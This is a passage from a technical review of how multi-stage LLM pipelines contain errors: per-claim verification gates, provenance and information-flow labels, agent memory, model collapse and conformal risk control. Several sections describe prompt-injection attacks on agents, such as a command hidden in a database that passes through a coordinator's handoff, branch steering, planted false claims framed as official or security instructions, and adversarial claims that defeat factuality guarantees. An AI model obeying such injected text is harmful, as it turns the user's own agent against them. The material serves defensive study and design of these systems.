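The gates described so far pass or block a whole output. That works for a single figure but badly for a page of text. Suppose an analysis contains ten claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and a verifier flags 75% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. It will flag at least one claim in 59% of such analyses. A gate that blocked all of those analyses would discard about nine correct claims each time.

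Real text also contains claims that the verifier can't confirm or refute because no available source covers them. If the gate fails closed on these claims, little gets through, and if it fails open, later stages treat guesses as facts. A gate that checks each claim separately can instead drop the false claims, pass the verified ones and quarantine the rest with a provenance label marking them as unverified.

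### How a label passes from inputs to results

A label is useful only if later calculations carry it forward. The basic rule is that a result should be trusted no more than its least trusted input. In the financial pipeline, suppose a person has checked the accounts behind last year's cost, but nobody has checked this year's. Any figure calculated from both years' costs should then be labelled unverified.

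| Item | Made from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's cost, $65.7 billion | Checked accounts | Verified |
| This year's cost, $71.2 billion | The extraction stage's reading of the filing | Unverified |
| Rise of 8.3% | Both costs | Unverified |
| Sentence blaming supply chains | The 8.3% rise | Unverified |

Computer security has used such rules for decades. *SPA* (2026) cites the Biba model, in which low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) write the rule as an operation on labels. Combining two "trusted" labels gives "trusted", and any combination that includes "untrusted" gives "untrusted". A label can also be the set of people who could have written a value. The label of a combined value is then the union of the sets, so a text that draws on one document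 by Ann and Bob and another by Bob and Carol carries all three names.

A program can trace which inputs went into each result of ordinary code, but nobody can yet do this precisely for a language model. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) therefore concludes that a model's output has to carry the labels of everything in its prompt. If even one sentence in the prompt is labelled unverified, the whole reply must be too.

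The rule sets only an upper limit on an output's label. A program that divides two verified numbers can label the result verified, but a model can misread a verified table. The model's output should therefore start as unverified, even if all its inputs are verified.

### When everything ends up unverified

If a paragraph draws on 12 figures and each has a 90% chance of being verified, the whole paragraph can be labelled verified only 28% of the time. As later stages combine paragraphs, soon almost no output qualifies for the label. *Trident* (2026) calls this label creep, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls it label explosion.

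Costa and colleagues measured the effect on task completion using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They gave a GPT-4o agent a single label for its whole conversation and blocked important actions once the agent had read any untrusted data. Even with no attack under way, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and of messaging tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%. Completion of travel tasks hardly fell, because most of their actions didn't require trusted data.

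One remedy is to label smaller pieces. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, puts each untrusted value in a variable. The model sees the variable's name and can pass it to a tool, but the text stays out of the conversation and so doesn't lower the conversation's label. With the same rules in force, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the messaging tasks, which is better but still far below the rates for an agent without restrictions.

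The other remedy is an explicit verification step that raises a label. In the financial pipeline, a gate could look up this year's cost in the filing, reject $71.2 billion and record $63.1 billion as verified. A program would then recompute the change as a 4% fall, and that result would inherit the verified label. The sentence about supply chains needs its own check, because verified figures don't establish why a cost changed.

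When a check raises a figure's label, the label should name that check. In the earlier Bayes example, 1.4% of the figures that passed the gate were still wrong. If a report uses 12 figures that passed and their errors are independent, there is about a 15% chance that at least one is wrong, even though all 12 are labelled verified. The label should also list the figure's inputs, so that a program can update everything that depends on that figure when its status changes.

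### A layer that tracks individual claims

Xie and colleagues built a layer of this kind for systems of several agents. It sits between the agents, intercepts every message and keeps a record of all claims so far, split into confirmed and unverified ones. It handles each message in five steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false separately.
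2. A small language model, DeBERTa-v3-small, compares each claim with the confirmed ones. A claim that follows from them is green, a claim that contradicts them is red, and any other claim is yellow.
3. A policy decides what to do with yellow claims. The low-intervention policy forwards them with a tag that marks them as uncertain. The balanced policy verifies those that come from hubs and tags the rest. The strict policy verifies them all.
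4. To verify a claim, the layer searches a knowledge base for evidence, and GPT-4o-mini judges the result. A true claim becomes green and joins the confirmed list, a false one becomes red, and an unresolved one stays yellow.
5. If the message contains a red claim, the layer sends it back with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. Otherwise it releases the message.

The layer caps the number of rewrites. If a claim is still red after the last rewrite, the layer deletes it and forwards the rest of the message. If a claim is still yellow, the layer forwards it with a high-risk tag and keeps it off the confirmed list. Xie and colleagues call this last step a circuit breaker, but it is closer to a gate with a retry limit, because it removes single claims and never stops the flow.

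Suppose the analysis stage sends the message "The cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, up 8.3%." If the confirmed list already contains $63.1 billion from the filing, the first claim is labelled red and the message goes back. If the list has no figure for this year, both claims are labelled yellow. The low-intervention policy would forward them with tags. The strict policy would catch the error if the knowledge base includes the filing.

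The confirmed list is also a weak point, because anything that follows from it turns green and is added to it, so one false entry can lead to more. If $71.2 billion got onto the list, the 8.3% rise would turn green and the correct figure of $63.1 billion would turn red.

DeBERTa therefore serves to limit incorrect green labels. In a test on human-labelled claims, it wrongly gave green to 2.3% of the claims that didn't follow from the evidence, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini and none for a larger version of DeBERTa. The percentages fit a test set of only 52 claims, in which 2.3% would be a single mistake.

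### How well the layer worked

Xie and colleagues tested the layer in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge questions. In each run, they planted one false claim in a message, either stated plainly or framed as an official instruction or an urgent security matter. They then checked whether the final output was free of the claim and whether it was still usable.

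The comparison includes three other defences. With self-reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. A whole-message guard replaces any message it classifies as unsafe with a placeholder. A routing guard blocks unexpected transitions between agents.

| Defence | Free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
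| Whole-message guard | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Claim layer, low intervention | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim layer, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The guard that passed or blocked whole messages kept the false claim out of most outputs, but only about one run in nine produced a usable result. This is good evidence that filtering whole messages is too coarse, although a guard that sent messages back for rewriting might have done better.

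The averages overstate how well self-reflection works, because a third of the runs used the plain version of the claim, which agents rarely adopted anyway. In the other two thirds, self-reflection kept about 6% of outputs free of the claim, while the claim layer kept 86% to 93% free of it. The strict policy gained five percentage points over the low-intervention policy but used 2.7 times as many tokens per safe completion, so it is worth using only where an error would have serious consequences.

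The layer did worst in LangGraph. When the claim appeared as a security matter, 76.7% of outputs were free of it under all three policies. Extra verification made no difference here, which suggests that the knowledge base or the judging model could not detect the remaining errors. When the claim appeared as an official instruction, 58.3% of outputs were free of it with low intervention and about 85% with the other two policies.

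The most useful tests switched off parts of the strict version. With no defence, 2.2% of outputs were free of the false claim. When the layer still split and checked the claims but no longer blocked messages or sent them back, the figure was 3.1%. That difference could easily be chance, and checking raised token use from 7,365 to 34,991. Detecting false claims therefore does almost no good unless the system acts on the results. The version that blocked without screening or verifying reached 14.4%, and the version that handled whole messages instead of single claims reached 40.0%, with very large variation between runs.

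The next model may ignore a tag in the text, as often happened with the notes in Singh and Pawar's pipeline. The low-intervention policy relies on such tags for yellow claims, so its good results probably come more from blocking red claims. Reliable quarantine requires ordinary code that keeps a claim away from the steps that must not use it.

### Labels that control what an agent may do

Security researchers have built systems that enforce labels in code to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and an agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best-known designs, CaMeL, from 2025. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted data but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the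 program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program, though it can influence which of the planned branches runs. FIDES, also from 2025, plans as it goes and checks before an important action that no untrusted text influenced the decision to act. It can apply different rules to different parts of an action, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message but accepting an untrusted body. With these checks on, no real attack in AgentDojo succeeded against FIDES.

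Both designs work poorly when the data determines what has to be done, as when a user asks an agent to deal with the requests in an email. The Trident paper introduces a benchmark of 45 tasks that require reading such content. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, CaMeL completed 7.4% of them, FIDES without user approvals 4.4% and Trident 60.7%. The benchmark targets the problem that Trident addresses, and FIDES did much better when a user could approve blocked actions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of tasks under attack, compared with 64.4% for Trident.

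*Trident* gives its planning model information about untrusted text only through answers from a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among three suppliers carries log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the system allows B bits in total, including signals that a step succeeded or failed, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᴮ different courses of action. A typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals. Even 24 bits allow 16.8 million courses of action, too many for the limit itself to have stopped the attacks. Hiding the text from the planning model, the rules for each tool call and the user's review stopped them.

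Labels can get lost at a handoff, as Peters-Gill et al. showed with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The first agent fetched records from a database, a coordinator summarised them, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. The coordinator correctly treated the records as untrusted but then inserted the summary into its instruction to the third agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted request from its user, including a command an attacker had hidden in the database.

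Multi-CaMeL gives every handoff two channels. One carries the instruction, which the interpreter rejects if any part of it came from a tool. The other carries the data and its labels. In 949 attacked tasks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 13.4 percentage points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 0.85 points.

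An ordinary pipeline loses labels whenever it pastes a figure into the next stage's prompt as plain text. The analysis stage receives "$71.2 billion" with no sign that the figure is unverified. Passing the figure and its label together in a separate data field would preserve the label.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "taint" more loosely. A second model judges whether each tool call fits the user's request, without tracking labels, and the agent gets one chance to correct a rejected call. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 0.65%, but it gives no guarantee, because the judging model can be wrong.

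### Why a trusted label does not mean a true claim

Information-flow labels record "what sources influenced this data" (*Language-Based Agent Control*, 2026). If the extraction stage misreads a company's own filing, which is a trusted source, and outputs $71.2 billion, the wrong figure is still labelled trusted because no untrusted source influenced it. The correct figure would be labelled untrusted if it came from a stranger's email.

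False content can also pass through an approved action. In Trident's main example, an agent pays a caterer's invoice that arrived by email. The account number must come from the company's supplier records, so an attacker can't redirect the money. The amount may come from the email, up to $5,000, because no trusted record contains it. An invoice for $4,900 instead of $490 would go through. According to the paper, Trident does not judge whether content is true or prevent misleading summaries.

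*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a related attack called branch steering, in which false information makes an agent take a harmful branch of a plan that the system has already approved. In the financial pipeline, an accidental error could have the same effect. If the plan is to alert investors whenever costs rise by more than 5%, the false 8.3% rise triggers the alert without breaking any rule.

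*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that four independent systems left the same few cases unsolved. In one, the user asks the agent to make a payment as a document directs, and an attacker controls the document. The paper interprets these cases as a limit of the whole approach rather than a flaw in any one design.

A pipeline's provenance label should therefore list separately the sources that could have influenced a value and the checks the value has passed. A payment step could then require a label showing that the account number came from a trusted source and that the amount matched the purchase order.

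### Agent memory and shared databases

An unverified figure does more damage if it outlasts the run that produced it. Suppose the pipeline saves this year's cost to the company's database as $71.2 billion, without labelling it as unverified, when the true cost is $63.1 billion. Next year's cost is $65.0 billion, a rise of 3%, but the analysis stage compares it with the stored figure and reports a fall of 8.7%. The new figure and the arithmetic are both correct, and the old figure looks like an established fact because it comes from the company's own database.

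The label therefore has to be stored with the value. FIDES gives everything a tool writes a label at least as restrictive as the labels on the data used to produce it. Trident is stricter and starts each agent task by treating anything an earlier task wrote as untrusted. For reports, a database could give later runs only verified rows and keep the rest in a separate table until they have been checked.

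Many agents also keep a memory of past tasks and consult it when a similar one comes up. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that errors in stored records spread to later tasks. When the researchers added noise to a driving agent's initial memory, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs. *KEEPER* (2026) describes false claims that persist even as an agent repeatedly revises its notes.

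Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, explain how an error can come back even after someone deletes it. Suppose an agent finds this year's cost in the second column of one filing and stores the rule "use the second column". In a later filing the second column contains last year's figures, but the agent follows the rule and saves a record of the run. When it next looks for lessons in its records, it finds that it used the second column and derives the same rule again. Deleting the first rule leaves both the record and the new rule in place.

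They propose storing records of what happened and how each task turned out, but no rules. For each new task, the agent can draw up temporary guidance from these records and discard it afterwards. They tested this with Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B on household, shopping and science tasks in simulated environments. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task set, agents solved 60% of new tasks with temporary guidance, 54% with records alone, 49% with stored rules (with or without records) and 41% without memory.

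Adding rules to the records made results worse. This fits the explanation that the agent reproduced errors, though Wang and colleagues have only indirect evidence for it. Their method also chooses what kind of guidance to write for each task, which may account for some of its advantage over plain records. The stored records can still carry errors forward. In the simulated environments, the agent learns whether it succeeded, but a business pipeline that failed silently would record the bad run as a success.

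Checking a memory before storing it has drawbacks too. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) used three models to test several ways of verifying 400 memories that agents had written. Requiring support for more details could make a verifier reject more valid memories, and no method reliably separated good memories from bad ones. This is another reason to store doubtful memories with a label instead of forcing a choice between keeping and deleting them.

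### Data that trains the next model

A company may also train the next version of a model on its pipeline's outputs. Errors in those outputs then become part of the model, where they can no longer be labelled. Shumailov and colleagues made this danger widely known in 2024 by repeatedly training models on the unfiltered output of earlier versions. The models' output drifted away from the original data and became less varied, an effect called model collapse.

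Later research asked how good a verifier has to be to prevent this. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied training examples with two possible answers, of which a share p are wrong. A verifier keeps a correct example with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. The training set then contains correct and wrong examples in the ratio (1 − p)·φ to p·ψ. These are equal when p reaches

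p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a model trained on the examples a verifier keeps learns whichever answer is in the majority. It is therefore always right if the share of wrong examples before filtering is below a certain threshold, and always wrong if the share is above it. Without a verifier, the threshold is 50%. A verifier that keeps 95% of correct examples and 25% of wrong ones raises it to 79%.

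That is less reassuring than it sounds, because real tasks have more than two possible answers and limited data. The formula also uses only average rates, so it can't represent a verifier that catches most errors but always misses one kind.

Feng and colleagues trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. For 60.4% of problems, at least one of its 50 candidate answers was accurate to within 1%, but its own first choice was that accurate for only 19.2%, so it needed an outside verifier to pick out the good answers. A stronger model isn't always a better verifier. When Llama-2 wrote news summaries as training data, letting Llama-3 select among them gave worse results than letting Llama-2 select its own.

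*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models this process mathematically over many rounds of retraining. The verifier has its own estimate of the truth and accepts any example close enough to it. Early rounds can improve the trained model because the verifier removes random errors. In the long run, the trained model converges to the verifier's estimate, including any errors in it. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not the estimate it converges to.

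The early gains appeared in an experiment with handwritten digits. An image generator started from 500 real images and was retrained 40 times on its own filtered output. Its digits were then about as sharp as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images deteriorated badly.

For an extraction model, the verifier's estimate of the truth is whatever the gate accepts. If the gate never detects last year's cost recorded under this year's date, these errors enter every round of training as correct answers, and the next model learns to produce more of them. Yi and colleagues list mixing in real data as an established way to stabilise retraining, which here means including filings whose figures a person has read.

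## Statistical limits on how many errors get through

When a stage breaks, the share of wrong outputs among those the next gate releases goes up. A team can use statistics to limit that share to, for example, 5%. It needs a confidence score for each output, such as the share of repeated model calls that gave the same answer. It also needs a calibration set, a sample of outputs that a person has marked right or wrong. The team uses the calibration set to choose a threshold that meets the limit, and the gate holds back every output that scores below the threshold. Under certain assumptions, the team can prove that the limit will hold for new outputs.

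### Two meanings of a 5% error rate

A 5% limit on errors can apply to all outputs or only to the released ones. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives 100 questions, answers 10 of them and gets two wrong. Its wrong-and-released rate is 2% (two of 100 questions), and its error rate among released outputs is 20% (two of 10 answers).

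The wrong-and-released rate differs most from the error rate among released outputs when a gate holds back many outputs. A gate that released only 4% of its outputs, all of them wrong, would meet a 5% limit on the wrong-and-released rate. Readers of the finished reports would rather have a limit on the error rate among released outputs, but that requires a different method and more data.

The table shows an invented calibration set of 500 extracted figures, of which 40 are wrong.

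| Threshold | Figures released | Wrong figures released | As a share of all 500 | As a share of released figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 40 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 450 | 30 | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 24 | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 250 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 2 | 0.4% | 4.0% |

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that limits the wrong-and-released rate. Let n be the number of calibration outputs, α the limit, and R(λ) the share of calibration outputs that are wrong and score at least λ. The rule picks the lowest threshold λ for which

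n/(n + 1)·R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term adds one extra error in case the next output is wrong. If m wrong outputs pass the threshold, the left side is (m + 1)/(n + 1). With n = 500 and α = 5%, m + 1 can be at most 25.05, so the gate may release at most 24 wrong figures from the calibration set. In the table, that gives a threshold of 0.6.

To see why this works, suppose it is already known whether output 501 is right. The ideal threshold is then the lowest one that releases at most 25 wrong outputs among all 501. The chosen threshold releases at most 24 wrong outputs among the first 500, and so at most 25 among all 501, which means it is at least as high as the ideal one. If the new output is equally likely to be any of the 501, the chance that it is wrong and passes the ideal threshold is at most 25/501, or 4.99%. A higher threshold cannot increase that chance.

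The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that the calibration outputs and the new output are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Calibrating on last year's filings and running on this year's may break this assumption. The second is that the loss, here the number of wrong outputs released, never increases as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this second condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the team has chosen. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof really depends on a form of stability, which losses that meet the condition always have.

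The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. With 500 outputs and 24 released errors, the true rate is typically within about one percentage point of 5%, and it exceeds 5% for almost half of all calibration sets. With fewer than 19 outputs, the imaginary error alone puts the calculated rate above 5%, so the gate can't release anything.

### Limiting the error rate among released outputs

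The error rate among released figures, in the last column of the table, falls to 2.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and then rises to 4.0% at 0.9, because the stricter threshold removes many correct figures along with a few wrong ones. Conformal risk control therefore doesn't apply to this rate. It gave a threshold of 0.6, at which 6% of the released figures are wrong.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, solve this by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test:

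1. Fix a list of thresholds before looking at the calibration set.
2. For each one, calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate among released outputs were α.
3. Accept the thresholds for which this probability is at most δ divided by the number of thresholds, where δ is the risk of being misled that the team will tolerate.
4. Use any accepted threshold, normally the lowest.

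With the five thresholds in the table, α = 5% and δ = 10%, each test needs a p-value of 2% or less. At a true error rate of 5%, the chance of at most five errors in 250 figures is 1.3%, so the threshold of 0.8 passes. At 0.9, the chance of at most two errors in 50 figures is 54%, so that threshold fails for lack of data, even though its observed error rate is below 5%. The other three fail because too many of their figures are wrong.

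Learn then Test guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true error rate among released outputs is at most α. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this guarantee therefore applies to the threshold a team actually uses, while other methods guarantee an average over calibrations.

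Stricter error limits require more calibration data. Even a threshold that releases no errors passes only if (1 − α)ⁿ is at most δ divided by the number of thresholds, where α is the error limit and n is the number of released calibration outputs. For ten thresholds and δ = 10%, *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives a minimum of 44 released outputs for a limit of 10% and 21 for a limit of 20%. By the same formula, a limit of 5% needs 90 and a limit of 1% needs 459.

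A team that tests thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, and stops at the first failure doesn't have to divide δ among them. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions, found this method brittle because one wrong answer among the few with the highest scores can end the search before any threshold is certified. For example, if the strictest threshold released 45 calibration outputs, a single error would make it fail a 5% limit at δ = 10%.

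No method can avoid holding back some outputs when the stage makes more errors than the limit allows. Suppose a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the gate releases a share p. At most αp of all outputs can be wrong and released, and at most 1 − p can be wrong and held back, so μ ≤ αp + 1 − p. Rearranging gives the smallest share that the gate must hold back:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

For the calibration set in the table, that is 3.2%. The threshold of 0.8 holds back 50%, partly because the score doesn't cleanly separate right figures from wrong ones and partly because the sample is small.

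*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this formula as a test before any calibration. Kotte tried to certify open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral families, on extraction, question answering and classification. The best of three statistical tests gave a valid threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit, with limits up to 20%. On most datasets, the models were wrong far more often than the limits allowed. Agreement between repeated answers was the best score on seven of eight datasets, but it reached only 0.60 to 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A stronger model would pass more often, mainly because it makes fewer errors.

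### Deleting doubtful claims from a text

A gate that checks a page of text can delete the least certain claims and release the rest. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to choose the threshold, the score below which claims are deleted. GPT-4 wrote each answer, split it into claims and scored each claim by how often it appeared in five alternative answers. The researchers labelled the claims by hand and found, for each of these calibration answers, the lowest threshold that left only correct claims. With 50 calibration answers and a target of 80%, the method sorts their thresholds from low to high and uses the 41st (0.8 × 51, rounded up). A new answer then has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claims after the deletions.

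Deleting roughly half the claims in GPT-4's short biographies, where it made many mistakes, raised the share of answers without a false claim from 25–30% to about 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, deleting a tenth raised it by about as much. Each test had only 50 questions, and the result varied by about nine points depending on which answers were used for calibration.

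This method counts a text with no claims left as free of errors, so it limits the wrong-and-released rate. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) applied claim filtering to systems that search for documents as they answer, with models including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-6 Luna. At a target of 95%, only 17% to 60% of questions got an answer, and 11% to 43% of the claims survived. Of the non-empty answers, 89% to 96% were fully supported. In the case where 83% of answers were empty, the 95% target would have been met even if only 71% of the rest had been fully supported.

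Other work addresses weaknesses in the original rule. Deleting one step from a chain of reasoning can leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this problem. An average error rate can also hide a high rate in one group. If a tenth of all filings have an unusual layout and half of their figures are wrong and released, the overall rate can still be only 5%. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) makes the guarantee hold within each group, which requires enough labelled examples of every group. Its theory also shows that a valid rule may keep very few claims. Keeping more of them at the same error target requires a better score.

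### Adding up the limits of several stages

A finished report is wrong only if at least one stage introduced an error. By the union bound, the chance of that is at most the sum of the stages' separate chances. Three stages limited to 2% each therefore give at most 6%, whether or not their errors tend to coincide. At 2% each, the total would be 5.9% if the errors were independent and 2% if they always fell on the same reports.

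In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) states the rule for any chain of stages, however the team obtained the individual limits. Li also proves a version for stages whose limits hold whenever all earlier stages were right. The chance of a fully correct run is then at least the product of the stages' success rates, which is 94.1% for three stages at 98% each. This version suits the analysis stage, which a team can calibrate on figures that a person has corrected.

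The 6% is a share of all reports the pipeline starts. If the gates hold back half of them, up to 12% of the finished reports could be wrong.

Splitting a limit between stages can also be wasteful. *ConRAD* (2026) studied three-step database queries, with a limit on the share of correct answers the system may miss. Using the union bound to divide that limit among the steps forced each step to accept so many doubtful candidates that more than 60% of the final results were false.

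### When the inputs change

Each stage's error limit has to hold for the inputs it actually receives. Suppose the analysis stage makes errors on 0.5% of simple filings and 15.5% of complicated ones. If 900 of 1,000 filings are simple, its error rate is 2%. If a faulty upstream gate then blocks two thirds of the simple filings, the analysis stage receives 300 simple and 100 complicated ones, and its error rate rises to 4.25% even though the stage itself has not changed. With two other stages still at 2%, the bound for the pipeline rises from 6% to 8.25%.

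A model update upstream can also invalidate the calibration by changing which mistakes reach the next stage. Updating that stage's own model is worse, because a confidence score of 0.8 may then correspond to a different error rate than before. After either update, the team has to label new outputs and recalibrate.

Li tested how well calibration transfers between datasets, using open language models that sort network traffic into types of attack. Each model returns a set of possible labels, calibrated so that the set usually contains the true one. When the models were calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the sets missed the true label 100% of the time in all 12 tests, even where the model's first choice was right for 78% of the traffic. The failure was easy to detect because 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. A gate that blocked output whenever the set was empty would have let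 few errors through, but it would also have blocked nearly all the correct answers.

Failures were less visible when Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another. The threshold broke its 10% error limit in 14 of 16 cases. The models got 40% to 84% of the new tasks wrong, so no method could have met the limit without holding back at least a third of the outputs. Adjusting the threshold as results came in also failed in 14 cases. A monitor that received the correct answer for every output, including those it held back, never broke the limit, but it released most outputs only on easier data. Kotte proves that feedback on released outputs alone can't restore the guarantee when inputs may change in any way. A team therefore has to check some of the outputs its gate blocks as well as some that it releases.

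The statistical limit on errors applies only while the inputs have not changed since calibration. Distribution tests can detect a change, and a circuit breaker can then stop the flow until the team has recalibrated.

### Calibrating the whole pipeline at once

Calibrating individual steps in an agent's run is difficult because each step depends on what the agent did before. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that better calibration of single steps does not guarantee that the whole run is calibrated. Complete runs are a more natural unit for calibration because, if the tasks come from the same source, runs can be exchangeable even though their steps are not. A team can run the full pipeline on labelled tasks, score each final report and choose a threshold as if the pipeline were one stage.

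*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) certifies the error rate among accepted answers for a complete pipeline that proposes answers to mathematics problems, translates them into Lean, searches for proofs and selects an answer. The certificate applies with every component frozen. In one version of the procedure, 12 of 20 random divisions of the data produced a certificate, so whether the pipeline passed depended heavily on which problems were in the calibration set. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates two thresholds together, one for a judging model's first verdict and one for a second attempt on uncertain cases. This method kept more verdicts than a judge that abstained on uncertain cases without a second attempt, and its error rate stayed at or below the limit in every test.

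*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) instead combines the stages' own scores. Each stage's output gets a score for how doubtful it is, and the pipeline's score is the highest of these. All the stages' scores are below a threshold exactly when the highest one is, so one calibration covers every stage. Kotte tested this on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to database entries and assigns each a type. The pipeline used BERT, GENRE and RoBERTa, which are much older and smaller than today's language models. With a target of 90%, the method covered 96.4% of cases, compared with 93.4% for the union bound and 86.5% for stages calibrated separately.

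The stages' scores measure the model's confidence in its predicted label, not in the true label. A case therefore counts as covered when no stage's confidence is unusually low, even if the answer is wrong, so these percentages are not accuracy rates. At a target of 80%, coverage was 76.6%, below the guarantee. The calibration and test data probably differed, since coverage of the first stage rose from 86.0% to 90.2% when Kotte pooled and reshuffled them. This difference also explains part of the poor result for separately calibrated stages. The idea of a single score is sound, but this experiment doesn't establish that it reduces errors.

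Sun and colleagues keep a separate limit for each stage but measure it on runs of the whole system. Their system is a cascade, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a larger one if its confidence is too low. Only one model's answer to each question can be accepted, so the models' wrong-and-released rates add up exactly to the cascade's. The team divides the total limit between the models and checks each share on new data with the (m + 1)/(n + 1) formula, which identifies any model that exceeds its share.

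With Llama-3.2-3B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen3-14B, the cascade passed only at very loose error limits, starting at 30% for school mathematics, 35% for general knowledge and 40% for everyday reasoning. At a limit of 45%, the observed error rates were 24%, 17% and 35% respectively, all below the limit. But GLM-4-9B alone was more accurate on all three tests and cost less, so a team should compare a certified pipeline with one good model before building the pipeline.

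Li's experiment had just two stages, one that classified network traffic and one that identified the attack variant, so the union bound was only slightly conservative. At a target of 90%, both stages' label sets contained the true label in 92.7% of cases on average, across six open models and two datasets. Counting joint failures directly gave a bound 13.7% tighter than the union bound, but only with a large audit sample. With a small sample, the uncertainty in the count outweighed the gain.

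### Errors the limits cannot cover

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so those inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration set. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) illustrates the effect by replacing some of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones written by GPT-5 nano. As the share of planted claims grew, factuality fell sharply to below the target. An attacker who knows how a pipeline scores its outputs could try to produce false claims that score even higher.

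A 5% limit handles rare disasters poorly because it counts every error equally, whether it misplaces a comma or sends a payment to the wrong account. Conformal risk control can weigh errors by their cost, but the imaginary error in its formula then has to be the worst possible one. If the limit is an average loss of $20 per report and the worst error costs $100,000, the team needs at least 4,999 labelled reports, even if none of them contains an error. Counting disasters separately is no easier, because showing with 95% confidence that they happen in fewer than one in 10,000 reports takes about 30,000 reports without a disaster.

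The guarantee also covers only the errors that the calibration labels identify. If the labels miss half of the wrong outputs, the 24 errors that the rule allows are really about 48, and the true limit is close to 10% instead of 5%. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their data themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by paid crowd workers. Labels from a model can be just as bad. In Rao and colleagues' mathematics study, the judging models missed more than half of the solutions that experts rejected. If the person who labels the extracted figures checks only that each number appears somewhere in the filing, they will always mark last year's cost as correct when it is listed under this year's date.

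## Limiting the damage and recovering after an error gets through

When a circuit breaker opens, people are still waiting for the pipeline's results. The pipeline can respond in four ways.

| Response | Example in the financial pipeline | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | No report goes out until the extraction stage works again | Everyone waits, including customers whose filings the stage reads correctly |
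| Switch to simpler code | A program copies the cost from the machine-readable tags that US companies attach to their filings | It covers only figures that have a tag |
| Return a partial result | The report goes out without a cost analysis and says so | A later stage may treat the gap as a zero |
| Hand over to a person | An employee looks up the cost in the filing | People are slow |

The hypothetical extraction stage produces 1,000 figures a day, which would take a person 50 hours at three minutes each. A team can handle the few urgent reports manually and stop the rest.

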